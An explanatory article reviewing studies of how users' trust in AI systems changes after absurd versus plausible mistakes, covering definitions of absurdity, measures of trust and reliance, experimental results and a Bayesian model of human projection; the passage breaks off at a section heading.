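# How users revise trust after witnessing an absurd AI mistake

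## What is an absurd AI mistake, and how is trust measured?

An absurd AI mistake is an error on a task that most people find easy, or an answer that few reasonable people would have given. A plausible mistake is one that a competent person could have made. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), human-computer interaction and behavioural economics have studied how much people are willing to rely on an AI system after seeing it make either kind of mistake, and whether they judge the system correctly.

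One absurd AI mistake from late 2026 is miscounting coffee mugs in a picture. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test that Google DeepMind released in November, asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Most people can see that the answer is four, but the paper reports that several models from different companies get it wrong. Several also fail to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a picture of a neon sign. The test has 544 prompts of this sort.

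### Two working definitions

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, scored the absurdity of AI mistakes in two ways. For maths problems, they used human difficulty, the share of people who get a problem wrong. To measure it, they gave online participants 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school test and paid them for correct answers. By this measure, a ChatGPT error is absurd if nearly everyone solves the problem and plausible if most people also get it wrong.

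That score is less useful for open questions, where an answer can go wrong in many ways. So for Dewey, a parenting chatbot that sometimes misreads what a parent is asking, Dreyfuss and Raux scored how much each reply differed from a useful answer. They did this by asking what share of reasonable people would have misunderstood the question in the same way. In their example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. A reply about whether to install the seat in the front or the back of the car doesn't help, but it is closer to a useful answer than a reply that recommends a brand of baby food.

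The same mistake can be absurd under one definition and not the other. A system that reads a clock as 3:14 when it shows 3:15 has failed an easy task, but its answer is nearly right. A system that answers a hard question about inheritance tax with advice on pruning roses has failed a task that most people would also fail, but no person would give that answer. A finding under one definition may therefore not hold under the other.

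Judging which tasks are easy is also harder than it looks. One question that circulated online in early 2026 was whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away if you want to wash your car. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that models such as Gemini and DeepSeek tend to recommend walking because the distance is short. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a 100-metre version twenty times without further instructions and got no correct answers. For the AI company Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times and found that 33 of the 53 never got it right.

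Wunderlich also arranged for 10,000 people to answer the question, and 28.5% of them chose to walk, even though this looks like a textbook absurd mistake. People got about 33% of Dreyfuss and Raux's maths problems wrong, so by the first definition the car wash question is only slightly easier than an average problem from that school test. GPT-5 answered correctly seven times out of ten, about as often as the public. The 28.5% may be too high, since people tapping one of two buttons have little reason to think. Still, Wunderlich had expected far more people to say "drive", and most readers probably would have expected that too. People who laugh at an AI's mistake have usually seen the answer already, which makes the question seem easier.

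So measured difficulty can differ from the difficulty users perceive, and users probably react to the difficulty they perceive. There is stronger evidence that the mug question is easy for people. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), at least three of four human raters had to answer each of the exam's seed questions correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8%. Kelly and colleagues also required "Shock Value", meaning that a failure had to look absurd given what people think the model can do, so absurdity depends partly on expectations.

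### Severity, frequency, confidence and ease of noticing

A mistake's absurdity is separate from the harm it does, though people often confuse the two. Miscounting mugs is absurd but harmless, while missing a faint fracture on an X-ray is a mistake that a radiologist could also make, and the patient may suffer for it. Dreyfuss and Raux partly addressed this problem by pairing real Dewey replies that parents had rated as equally useless but not equally reasonable. Any difference in trust within a pair therefore can't come from one reply being more useful than the other.

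How often an AI makes mistakes is also separate from how absurd those mistakes are. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) varied the two independently in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. Participants watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams and saw it fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Outside the laboratory, it is difficult to know how often absurd mistakes occur, because researchers build the tests to find them. Wu and colleagues kept questions that made a strong model fail, and Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one of five current models had got wrong. Wu and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7, the best of their 12 models, avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases, but this doesn't mean that the model gets nearly half of everyday questions wrong.

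AI models can word the same mistake with more or less confidence. One car wash reply that Wu and colleagues reproduce calls walking "definitely faster and more convenient". In Wunderlich's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a less certain answer, which mentioned that one might need to drive the car into an automatic wash but still chose walking.

Absurd mistakes can also be hard to notice. A user can spot a wrong count at once in the picture of mugs, but probably won't when a system counts objects in a thousand pictures. In Wunderlich's test, two models from the search company Perplexity gave the right answer, "drive", on the grounds that walking burns calories, producing food takes energy, and walking 50 metres therefore pollutes more than driving. A user who read only the answer would have missed the absurd reasoning.

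Each of the four factors could change trust on its own. If the absurd errors in an experiment also have worse consequences or are easier to spot than the plausible ones, a larger loss of trust is weak evidence that absurdity caused it.

### Jaggedness

Jaggedness is a pattern of ability in which a system fails at things people find easy and succeeds at things they find hard. It describes a system's whole record, whereas an absurd error is a single event. A system that is bad at everything will make many absurd errors without being jagged.

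At the start of 2025, the stock example was ChatGPT, which could pass an MBA exam but miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". That example is dated, but AI models still fail at some easy tasks while succeeding at hard ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that Google's Gemini Deep Think earned a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analog clocks was right 50.1% of the time. People score 90.1%, according to a summary by United Nations University.

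By November 2026 the strongest models were solving research-level mathematics. Kelly and colleagues cite formally verified progress, made with AI's help, on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe fluid flow. On their exam of easy questions, the top five models answer 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. A stricter score groups the prompts into families of four close variants and tests each variant four times. A model gets credit for a family only if all 16 answers are correct. On that score the top five average 85.8%. Faisal reports scores of 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18 models tested, and 73.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

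Faisal also puts Astra's single-try score at 97.8%. If its errors were random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 70% of the time (0.978 to the 16th power). It did much better, so its errors must cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception. A user could in principle learn to be careful with pictures, which would be impossible if the failures were scattered evenly.

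Some of the weak spots are not visual. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI closely, complains that Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's opinion, but the failure he describes is closer to Dewey's than to a miscounted mug.

A model that gets an easy question wrong may still be able to answer it. Jo raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the car wash question from 0% to 85% with instructions that made it state the goal of the task before answering. Wu and colleagues likewise found that models could often supply the missing common sense once the distracting details were gone.

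### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's willingness to depend on a system because they expect it to perform well. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, distinguish it from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system and consists of qualities like competence and reliability. Perceived accuracy, which is narrower than trust, is how often the user thinks the system is right.

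Reliance is what the user does, such as accepting an answer or handing over a task. People can rely on a system they don't trust if their deadline is in an hour or their employer requires it. They can also trust a system but choose not to use it because they enjoy doing the work themselves.

Trust calibration is how closely a user's trust matches the system's real performance. If a system is right 80% of the time and a user believes it is right 95% of the time, losing some trust would improve the user's calibration. Judging whether a drop in trust after an absurd mistake is good or bad therefore requires comparing the user's trust with the system's record.

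Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. This requires more of the user than calibration does. Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 cases right, and a user who knows this accepts 80 of its answers at random. On average, the user accepts 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones, and rejects 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones. That makes 68 good decisions, compared with 80 if the user had accepted everything. The user's belief about the system is perfectly calibrated, but the user still makes poor decisions because they can't tell which answers are right.

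### Measures of trust

The easiest way to measure trust is with a rating scale. Ventura and colleagues showed 418 people in the UK an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Participants rated the system as a whole on a published questionnaire, the Trust in AI Scale, and gave further ratings after each case. Ratings measure the attitude directly, but a four out of five does not correspond to any particular accuracy, so it is hard to say whether a four is too high.

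Researchers can compare a user's estimate of an AI's accuracy, such as "right 90% of the time", with the true figure. They can also pay people for accurate estimates. Ventura and colleagues gave a bonus for accurate estimates of the system's quality, which rewarded care without rewarding high or low trust. But their participants had trouble telling trust, trustworthiness and accuracy apart when judging single cases, so separate survey questions about the three may measure the same thing.

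Researchers also measure trust through behaviour. In studies of advice, participants often answer a question, see the system's answer, and then may revise their own. If someone guesses 40, the system recommends 60 and the final answer is 50, the person has moved halfway toward the advice, and researchers record a weight of 0.5. To judge whether the move was wise, they also need to know whether the advice was right.

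Some studies measure trust with bets, in which participants earn money for being right. Anthis and colleagues paid participants 10 cents for each correct prediction of whether the AI tool would succeed. Dreyfuss and Raux had people assign 60 maths problems, one at a time, to a human or an AI, and paid them a small bonus for each problem their pick solved.

Willingness to pay measures trust more finely than a yes-or-no choice. In the second part of Anthis and colleagues' experiment, participants bid the most they would pay for one attempt with the tool, where a success earned 50 cents. The computer then drew a random price, and participants whose bid was at least that high paid the price and got the attempt. Because the bid affects whether participants buy but not the price they pay, they do best by bidding exactly what the attempt is worth to them. For someone who cares only about average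 winnings, that is 50 cents multiplied by the chance of success.

Bids still need careful interpretation. Participants who had seen the tool succeed nine times in ten bid 27 cents on average, as though the chance of success were 54%. Some may have disliked the risk, and others may have doubted they could write a good prompt, which participants had to do themselves at this stage.

Even two behavioural measures can give different results. Dreyfuss and Raux let participants choose between a link to the chatbot Dewey and a link to parenting articles, then recorded who used Dewey. Among those who had seen its more reasonable mistakes, 49% chose the Dewey link, but 3.3% used the chatbot afterwards.

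A user's trust rating can fall while their reliance stays the same. In an invented example, a bookkeeper sorts 85% of invoices correctly on her own and believes that her AI system sorts 98% correctly. One day it files a restaurant bill under livestock. She lowers her trust rating from six to four on a seven-point scale, and her estimate of the system's accuracy from 98% to 90%. She still gives it every invoice, because 90% is better than she can do. A researcher would see no change in the number of invoices she delegates, but might see a drop in what she would pay for the system. If a correctly sorted invoice is worth a dollar, the system's advantage over her own work has shrunk from 13 cents an invoice to 5. If another silly mistake lowered her estimate to 80%, below her own accuracy, she would stop using the system.

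Similarly, in Anthis and colleagues' experiment, whether the tool's errors fell on easy or hard diagrams had a small, statistically significant effect on how participants' ratings of AI's usefulness changed over the study. It had no significant effect on their bids, which measured what they would pay.

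## Do absurd mistakes cost more trust than plausible ones?

Absurd mistakes probably cost more trust than plausible ones, but the extra loss looks modest, and part of it arises because absurd mistakes are easier to spot. Three research teams found that people judged a system more harshly after it failed at something easy or gave a reply that missed the point of the question. Anthis and colleagues found no significant difference in what people would pay to use an AI tool. In a fifth team's data on guessing ages, most of the apparent sharp reaction to obvious mistakes disappears once the analysis accounts for people who hardly ever take an AI's advice.

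### Errors that users have to notice

The oldest evidence comes from Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006), which Wickens and Colcombe cite in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* for the point that how much people depend on automation may vary with how obvious its errors are. Participants looked for targets with the help of an automated aid. In one experiment, the aid missed targets on easy trials for some participants and on difficult trials for others. In another, it erred either on difficult trials alone or on both easy and difficult ones, and the researchers also varied whether its errors were misses or false alarms.

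In both experiments, participants whose aid made easy errors trusted it less on the difficult trials, and disagreed with it more, than participants whose aid had erred only on difficult trials. They also lowered their decision criterion, the amount of evidence a person wants before reporting a target, and performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

In the first experiment, participants whose aid missed only easy targets became suspicious of it on difficult trials, even though it was not missing difficult targets and those were the trials where they most needed help.

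It is less clear why the easy errors did this. Participants may have minded them more, or they may have noticed more of them. Someone who can see a target also sees that the aid has missed it, but if the target is hard to find, the person may miss it too and never learn that the aid was wrong. *Learning From the Slips of Others*, a study of brain activity and trust in automated agents, likewise explains that an easy task makes the automation's errors stand out.

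*How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2022) reports data that help to separate these explanations. The analysis covered 225 people who read sentences from descriptions of a laptop or a jacket that someone wanted to buy. Each sentence was labelled "laptop" or "jacket", and participants judged whether the label was right.

The researchers measured how hard the sentences were for humans by first having 54 other people sort them. Everyone sorted the easy sentences correctly, including one that asked for "lots of pockets and a hood". About 70% to 80% of people sorted the difficult sentences correctly. On the impossible ones, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one", people did about as well as a coin toss.

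The researchers then wrote the labels by hand, as though they came from five classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. Three of the classifiers labelled the same 30 sentences, ten easy, ten difficult and ten impossible, and each got 22 right (73%). One made all eight mistakes on easy sentences, one on difficult sentences and one on impossible sentences. Each participant saw one classifier's labels and then estimated how many of the 30 were correct.

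On average, participants thought the classifier with easy mistakes was 66% accurate, compared with 73% for the one with difficult mistakes and 78% for the one with impossible mistakes. All three differences were statistically significant. Participants therefore rated a classifier 12 percentage points less accurate when the same number of mistakes fell on easy sentences rather than impossible ones.

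Participants had no feedback, so this apparent penalty for absurdity may depend on which mistakes they noticed themselves. Papenmeier and colleagues recorded how often participants agreed with the labels, so we can check how many labels they thought were wrong at the time. The table below converts the average percentages into numbers of labels out of 30 and includes the two remaining classifiers, which made no mistakes.

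| Classifier | Actual mistakes | Labels participants rejected | Labels they later thought were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on easy sentences | 8 | 10.8 | 10.2 |
| Mistakes on difficult sentences | 8 | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| Mistakes on impossible sentences | 8 | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| No mistakes, sentences of all three kinds | 0 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| No mistakes, easy sentences only | 0 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

Participants caught nearly all the easy mistakes. With eight of ten labels wrong in each case, they rejected 79% of the labels on the easy sentences but only 33% of those on the impossible sentences. Some explained that they answered "yes" when a sentence could have been about either product, so most of the mistakes on the impossible sentences passed as correct answers.

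Participants seem mostly to have added up the errors they noticed, without giving absurd ones extra weight. Those who saw the easy mistakes later estimated that slightly fewer labels were wrong than they had rejected, whereas extra weight should have made their estimate higher than the number rejected. In the other four groups, the estimate was between one and two and a half labels higher than the number rejected, perhaps because participants remembered labels they had accepted with some doubt. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that clear mistakes may come to mind more easily when people form an opinion of a classifier. That is possible, but the counts give it little support.

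The experiment also measured something narrower than trust. A person can count a system's mistakes correctly and still worry more about some than others. The closest measure of general attitude was a seven-point rating of the classifier's performance, which averaged 5.29 after easy mistakes, 5.49 after difficult ones and 5.87 after impossible ones. The difference between easy and difficult was not significant. To avoid influencing participants, the researchers didn't tell them who or what had produced the labels. Some may have reacted differently had they known that a machine had labeled a hooded jacket as a laptop.

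### Errors that researchers point out

Dreyfuss and Raux avoided the problem of unnoticed errors in their school maths experiment by telling participants whether each answer was right. They ran it in December 2023 with answers from ChatGPT 3.5, a now very old model. Participants first solved ten problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. They thought it would get about 90% of the easiest problems right and about 65% of the hardest. It actually solved 82%, and did no better on problems that people find easy.

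In the main test, each participant estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved a particular problem from a pool of the hardest ones. The participant then saw ChatGPT's answer to a different problem, marked right or wrong, and estimated the chance again. Some participants saw it fail a problem that only about 9% of people get wrong, while others saw it fail one that about 77% get wrong. An accurate final estimate raised the chance of a 30-cent bonus.

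Participants' confidence in ChatGPT fell further after an easy failure than after a hard one. Among the 425 who saw it fail, each extra percentage point of human difficulty reduced the fall by 0.076 points, so the fall was about 5 percentage points larger after a typical easy failure than after a typical hard one. The effect is statistically significant but not large, given that participants started with an average estimate of 80% across the first ten problems.

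Difficulty mattered more when ChatGPT succeeded. By the same calculation, solving a hard problem raised participants' confidence about 13 points more than solving an easy one. An AI model can therefore gain rather more trust from an impressive success than it loses from an absurd mistake, at least when people see only one result.

Another group made the same estimates about a randomly chosen person instead of ChatGPT. Among the 114 who saw the person fail, failure on an easy task lowered estimates by about 11 points more than failure on a hard one, compared with about 5 points for ChatGPT. The human sample is small, and the difference could be due to chance. Still, the result gives no reason to think that people judge silly mistakes more harshly when a machine makes them.

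The 5-point figure may be too low for other tasks. Participants always had to predict whether ChatGPT would solve a hard problem, and Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may also reason directly from one problem to a similar one. If so, a failure on one hard problem would further lower predictions for another, making the measured difference smaller. Dreyfuss and Raux chose hard problems because participants were already nearly certain that ChatGPT could solve the easy ones, which left little room for estimates to rise.

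The experiment shows that beliefs changed after one failure, but not that anyone would stop using ChatGPT. A 5-point change in an estimate could easily not affect that decision.

### Useless answers that miss the point

Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment with Dewey, the parenting chatbot, comes closer to a real decision about whether to use an AI system. The participants were parents or expecting a child. One group of 451 read conversations in which Dewey misunderstood a question in a fairly reasonable way. Another group of 454 read paired conversations in which the same questions were worded differently and Dewey's replies were equally useless but less reasonable.

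Both groups lost confidence in Dewey as they read. In the group that read the less reasonable replies, the fall in expected performance was 80% larger and the fall in trust was 75% larger. At the end, 39% of that group asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the other group.

Dreyfuss and Raux also matched participants' IP addresses to see who went on to use Dewey. About 6 people (1.3%) did so after seeing the less reasonable replies, compared with about 15 (3.3%) in the other group. The difference was statistically significant, but one more user in the first group would have raised the p-value from 0.045 to about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. IP matching would also miss a parent who did the study on a laptop at work and tried the chatbot on a phone at home. The choice of link is much better evidence because it rests on several hundred decisions in each group.

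This is the strongest evidence that absurdity itself reduces trust. The researchers matched the replies for usefulness, and participants could read each reply in full and made a real choice at the end. The result is also less likely than in the experiment with laptops and jackets to depend on whether people noticed the mistake, since a parent who asks which car seat to buy and is told where to install it can see that the question is unanswered.

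However, participants were judging other people's conversations, and the ones they compared were failures. Dreyfuss and Raux's ratings show that most of Dewey's answers are highly useful. Someone who has already had ten good answers from a chatbot might forgive a strange one more easily than someone who has seen only its failures. The result may also not apply to a system that interprets the question correctly but then fails at an easy task.

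### Bids for a tool that fails at simple diagrams

Anthis and colleagues preregistered the prediction that failures on the simplest diagrams would lower people's bids more than failures on the most complex ones. Their 577 participants saw a summary of the tool's ten attempts before bidding, so nobody had to rely on their own count of its errors.

The number of errors clearly mattered. Participants bid an average of 27 cents for a chance to win 50 cents with the tool after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. The kind of error made much less difference. Participants bid an average of 23 cents after seeing easy failures and 25 cents after seeing hard ones. The estimated difference before rounding was a little over one cent and not significant. Anthis and colleagues had also predicted that the gap would grow when participants saw several errors, but it did not.

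This is weaker evidence against an absurdity penalty than it appears. The standard error of the difference was about as large as the difference, so the data are compatible with anything from a penalty of three or four cents to a small effect in the other direction. Since two additional errors cost two or three cents, an easy failure could be considerably more damaging than a hard one without this experiment detecting it. Anthis and colleagues chose the sample size to detect a difference of about five cents, nearly as large as the gap between one error and five.

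The tool's failures on "hard" tasks weren't very plausible either. The simplest diagrams had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven boxes and a fork. The complex ones take longer to draw, but most people who can draw three connected boxes can draw seven. Unlike Dreyfuss and Raux, who compared problems that 9% and 77% of people get wrong, Anthis and colleagues compared two tasks that most adults could probably finish. Participants in both groups may therefore have thought the tool was failing at something easy.

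Averaging the bids could also hide a reaction. The researchers showed the diagrams in order of difficulty to make the pattern of errors easy to see. A participant who noticed that the tool failed only on simple diagrams could sensibly bid less for help with those and more for help with complex ones. The average might then stay the same even though the participant had learned from the errors.

Participants also answered survey questions before and after the tasks, such as whether AI increased their productivity. Their expectations of AI's performance changed less favourably after easy failures than after hard ones, by 0.09 points. The p-value was 0.036, but it came from a one-sided test, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, so this is only slight evidence that easy failures affected participants' opinions. The questions were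 also about AI in general, so participants could have thought worse of the diagram tool without changing their answers.

### Advice that looked obviously wrong

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied how people respond to an AI's next piece of advice after it seems to have made an obvious mistake. "DGP" stands for data-generating process, here the process by which the AI arrives at its recommendations. They asked 377 people in the United States to look at 160 photographs of faces. For each face, participants gave the probability that the person was over 21, saw whether an AI rated the person as more likely to be over or under 21, and could then change their answer. Participants changed their answer in about 21% of rounds.

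Participants got no feedback during the task, so they never learned whether the AI was right. Kovach and colleagues instead looked for rounds in which the AI had probably seemed absurd, where a participant was at least 90% sure of the answer, the AI disagreed, and the participant then moved by no more than 5 percentage points. The participant also had to have changed an answer at least once before. This gave 3,122 rounds, about 5% of the total, from 264 participants.

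Participants changed their answers 10.7% of the time in the round after one of these apparent mistakes, compared with 22.0% after all other rounds. An obvious mistake thus seems to halve people's willingness to listen to the AI's next recommendation.

Most of that difference probably comes from how Kovach and colleagues selected the rounds. People who rarely change their answers are more likely to reject a surprising recommendation and less likely to change their answer in the next round. In an invented example, Ann and Ben each see 160 faces. Ann changes her answer in 5% of rounds and Ben changes his in 40%, and neither ever reacts to a mistake. Because Ann rejects surprising recommendations more often, 12 of her rounds fit the definition of an obvious mistake, compared with only 2 of Ben's. Together, they would be expected to change their answers after 10% of the apparent mistakes and after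 23% of the other rounds. These figures, which result from selection alone, are close to the real ones.

Kovach and colleagues compared each participant with their own usual behaviour and allowed for the round number, the participant's current confidence and the AI's current recommendation. The gap in how often people changed their answers then shrank from 11.3 percentage points to 0.7, which was not significant. Participants still moved slightly less toward the AI's recommendation, by 0.7 points on average, a significant difference. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and they call the evidence "only suggestive".

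Even a larger effect would be weak evidence about whether absurd mistakes reduce trust more than plausible ones. Many of the apparent mistakes were probably correct recommendations, since the AI was right about 76% of the time and participants' first answers were right about 62% of the time. The comparison rounds also included every other kind of advice, good and bad.

Participants were willing to believe the AI when it contradicted them. When they had put the chance that someone was over 21 at 10% or less and the AI said "over", they raised their estimate by an average of 29 percentage points. A recommendation that looks absurd at first can evidently make people doubt themselves, at least when the task is as uncertain as guessing a stranger's age.

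### Why the results differ

| Study | Mistakes compared | Did participants know what was wrong? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madhavan and colleagues | Errors on easy or difficult searches for a target | Easy errors were easier to see | Less trust and agreement after easy errors |
| Papenmeier and colleagues | Wrong labels on easy, difficult or impossible sentences | No, they had to judge | Perceived accuracy of 66%, 73% and 78% |
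| Dreyfuss and Raux, maths | Failure on an easy or a hard problem | Yes | Confidence fell about 5 points further after an easy failure |
| Dreyfuss and Raux, Dewey | Less or more reasonable replies, equally useless | They could tell from the reply | 39% against 49% chose the chatbot |
| Anthis and colleagues | Failures on simple or complex diagrams | Yes | Bids of 23 and 25 cents, not a significant difference |
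| Kovach and colleagues | Apparently obvious mistakes and all other rounds | No | 10.7% against 22.0% changed their next answer, with little difference after controls |

Anthis and colleagues suggest that their measurement method may partly explain why they found no effect on bids. The evidence doesn't fit a simple split in which absurd mistakes change what people believe about a system but not what they do. The parents who read Dewey's stranger replies were less likely to choose the chatbot, and Madhavan and colleagues' participants disagreed with their aid more often.

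Bids may be too insensitive to show a small change in belief. In the diagram experiment, four additional errors reduced the tool's success rate by 40 percentage points but lowered the average bid by only 6 cents. At that rate, the 5-point loss of confidence in the maths experiment would lower a bid by less than 1 cent. Even someone who cared only about average winnings would lower their bid by just 2.5 cents. Anthis and colleagues could not reliably detect a difference of either size, so the people they tested could have lost as much confidence as those in the maths experiment without a detectable change in their bids.

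The Dewey result is compatible with that of Anthis and colleagues for a similar reason. The difference between 39% and 49% is an effect of about 0.2 on a standard scale. Anthis and colleagues planned their study to detect an effect of 0.3, so they could easily have missed one the size of Dewey's.

Whether participants had to notice the errors themselves explains some of the other differences, including most of what Papenmeier and colleagues found and perhaps what Madhavan and colleagues found. It can't explain the maths experiment, where the researchers marked the answers for participants. If absurd mistakes reduce trust more only because people notice them, the extra loss of trust should have disappeared there, but about 5 points of it remained.

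Outside the laboratory, users usually have to find errors themselves, so absurd mistakes can damage a system's reputation much more than plausible ones, which are harder to notice. Suppose that each month, an AI system that prepares expense reports files a taxi ride under office plants and uses last week's exchange rate for a hotel bill. If the user always catches the misfiled taxi ride but catches the wrong exchange rate only one month in four, the absurd error will reduce trust four times as much over a year, even if the user minds both errors equally when they notice them. The user will also overestimate the system's accuracy.

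Familiarity with AI is a more speculative explanation. Anthis and colleagues asked participants how often they read or watched anything about AI. Among those who said rarely or never, people who had seen five easy failures bid less than people who had seen five hard ones. They also bid 9 cents less than people who had seen the same five easy failures but read or watched things about AI more often. People who follow AI may already know that it can fail at simple things, and so learn less from seeing it happen.

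That would also fit the timing of the studies. Dreyfuss and Raux ran their maths experiment when ChatGPT was a year old, and Anthis and colleagues published theirs in 2026, when many more people had seen a chatbot do something silly. But the two experiments differed in so many other ways that the dates are very weak evidence.

The subgroup result also needs caution. Anthis and colleagues found it among dozens of comparisons, although they corrected for the number of tests. It appeared only among people who had seen five errors. The standard error for the 9-cent difference was about 1 cent, roughly the same as for the main comparison of easy and hard failures, even though the subgroup comparison could draw on only about a sixth of the sample. The analysis may have treated each person's several bids as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is. Reading about AI is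 also different from using it. A better test would show the same mistakes to new and experienced users of a system, with enough people in each group to detect a difference of a cent or two.

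## Why might a failure on an easy task weigh more?

The extra loss of trust has five main explanations. People may treat a failure on an easy task as stronger evidence that the system is bad, or they may notice more of these failures. They may expect machines to be nearly perfect. Silly mistakes may be easier to remember, and a system that fails at easy tasks may seem impossible to predict. The first explanation fits the results best when people know which answers are wrong, and the second fits best when they have to find the errors themselves.

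The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If users just notice easy errors more often than hard ones, pointing out the hard ones would correct their view of the system. But it wouldn't help users who draw the wrong conclusion from errors they have already seen.

### Inference about ability

An employer learns more about an accountant from a mistake in adding two numbers than from a mistake about foreign tax law. Dreyfuss and Raux model this kind of reasoning. In their model, an observer watches an agent, either a person or an AI, and assumes that it has a single level of ability in a field such as school maths. Each task in the field has a single level of difficulty. The agent's chance of success, p(θ, δ), depends only on its ability θ and the task's difficulty δ. After each success or failure, the observer revises their belief about the agent's ability by Bayes' rule, the standard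 formula for updating on evidence, and uses the new belief to predict how the agent will do on every other task in the field.

The model makes three assumptions about p:

1. A more able agent is at least as likely to succeed at any given task.
2. Every agent is at least as likely to succeed at an easier task as at a harder one.
3. Success is better evidence of high ability when the task is harder, and failure is better evidence of low ability when the task is easier.

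The prediction that an easy failure is stronger evidence of low ability depends mainly on the third assumption, that a strong agent's failure rate divided by a weak agent's must be smaller on easy tasks than on hard ones. The paper prints this inequality backwards, which would make a hard failure the stronger evidence and contradict the paper's own prediction. The correct version holds for the standard formulas that test designers use to estimate students' ability, and Dreyfuss and Raux took those formulas as their starting point.

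Suppose an observer picks one AI system at random from 1,000 strong ones and 1,000 weak ones, so the odds that it is strong are even. The observer then watches it fail once.

| Task | Strong systems that fail | Weak systems that fail | Chance that a failed system is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 20 (2%) | 200 (20%) | 9% |
| Hard for people | 500 (50%) | 800 (80%) | 38% |
| Any task, if failures ignore human difficulty | 100 (10%) | 300 (30%) | 25% |

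In the first row, 220 systems fail and only 20 of them are strong, so the chance that this one is strong drops from 50% to 9%. In the second row, 1,300 systems fail and 500 of them are strong, so the chance drops only to 38%. An observer who accepts the figures in the first two rows is therefore right to lose more confidence after the easy failure.

But suppose the third row is true, and the systems fail as often on tasks that people find easy as on tasks they find hard. The right answer is then 25% after any failure. The observer calculates correctly but uses the wrong failure rates, so they overreact to the easy failure, ending at 9%, and underreact to the hard one, ending at 38%.

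The mistake also affects what the observer expects next. Before the failure, they think the system has a 35% chance of solving a hard task. This falls to 23% after an easy failure and 32% after a hard one. The actual chance was 80% and should have fallen to 75%.

Failure on an easy task is strong evidence of low ability only if able agents almost never fail at easy tasks. Some easy mistakes are slips that have little to do with ability, such as pressing the wrong key. If strong systems slip 1% of the time and weak ones 1.5%, a failure is very surprising from either kind of system but is only weak evidence of which kind made it. It leaves a 40% chance that the system is strong, slightly higher than after the hard failure above.

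### Human projection

The ability model works reasonably well for people, whose scores on maths tests tend to follow it. The trouble starts when users apply it to an AI and use the wrong scale of difficulty. Human projection is the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux write it as a weighted average:

perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × true AI difficulty

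The weight λ runs from 0 to 1. At 0, the user judges tasks by how hard they are for the AI. At 1, the user assumes that tasks are exactly as hard for the AI as for people. Suppose a task scores 10 for human difficulty and 50 for AI difficulty. A user with a λ of 0.75 estimates its difficulty for the AI at 20, and so overestimates how much a failure reveals about the AI's ability.

Dreyfuss and Raux derive λ from how little users know. In their account, a user first guesses that tasks are as hard for the AI as they are for humans, then gets a vague impression of what is actually hard for the AI. The vaguer the impression, the more weight the user gives to the first guess. Projection should therefore be strongest among people with little experience of AI.

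Participants' estimates before they saw any failure suggest that they expected ChatGPT to struggle more with problems that people find harder. For each extra 10 points of human difficulty, they rated ChatGPT's chance of success about 3 points lower, although human difficulty had almost no bearing on whether ChatGPT solved a problem. Participants who judged a randomly chosen person instead of ChatGPT rated the chance of success nearly 7 points lower.

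Dreyfuss and Raux think that much of the difference between the figures for humans and ChatGPT comes from a belief that machines are better at maths. The smaller figure for ChatGPT therefore may not mean that people project only about half of human difficulty onto it. Among the most optimistic tenth of the people judging humans, the decline was 3.5 points, nearly the same as for ChatGPT. This comparison isn't conclusive, because people who ignore difficulty give hard problems high estimates and so are more likely to end up in the optimistic tenth.

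The same idea applies to answers that miss the point. Dewey, the parenting chatbot, scores how similar a parent's question is to each question on a prepared list, then shows the answer to the highest-scoring one. Staff have checked the prepared answers, so a useless reply is usually a good answer to a different question. A person who responded to a question about car seats by recommending baby food would have to be badly confused or not listening. Dewey showed the baby food answer because it had the best score, and a reply that looks more sensible to a parent would be no better a sign of how well the system works.

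Human difficulty is a natural starting point for someone who knows almost nothing about an AI, and Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection irrational. Learning about each kind of task separately avoids false conclusions but takes much longer. A user who has seen an AI fail at long division would then have no opinion about whether it can do fractions. Whether projection is worthwhile depends on how closely the AI's failures follow human difficulty.

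### Noticing the error

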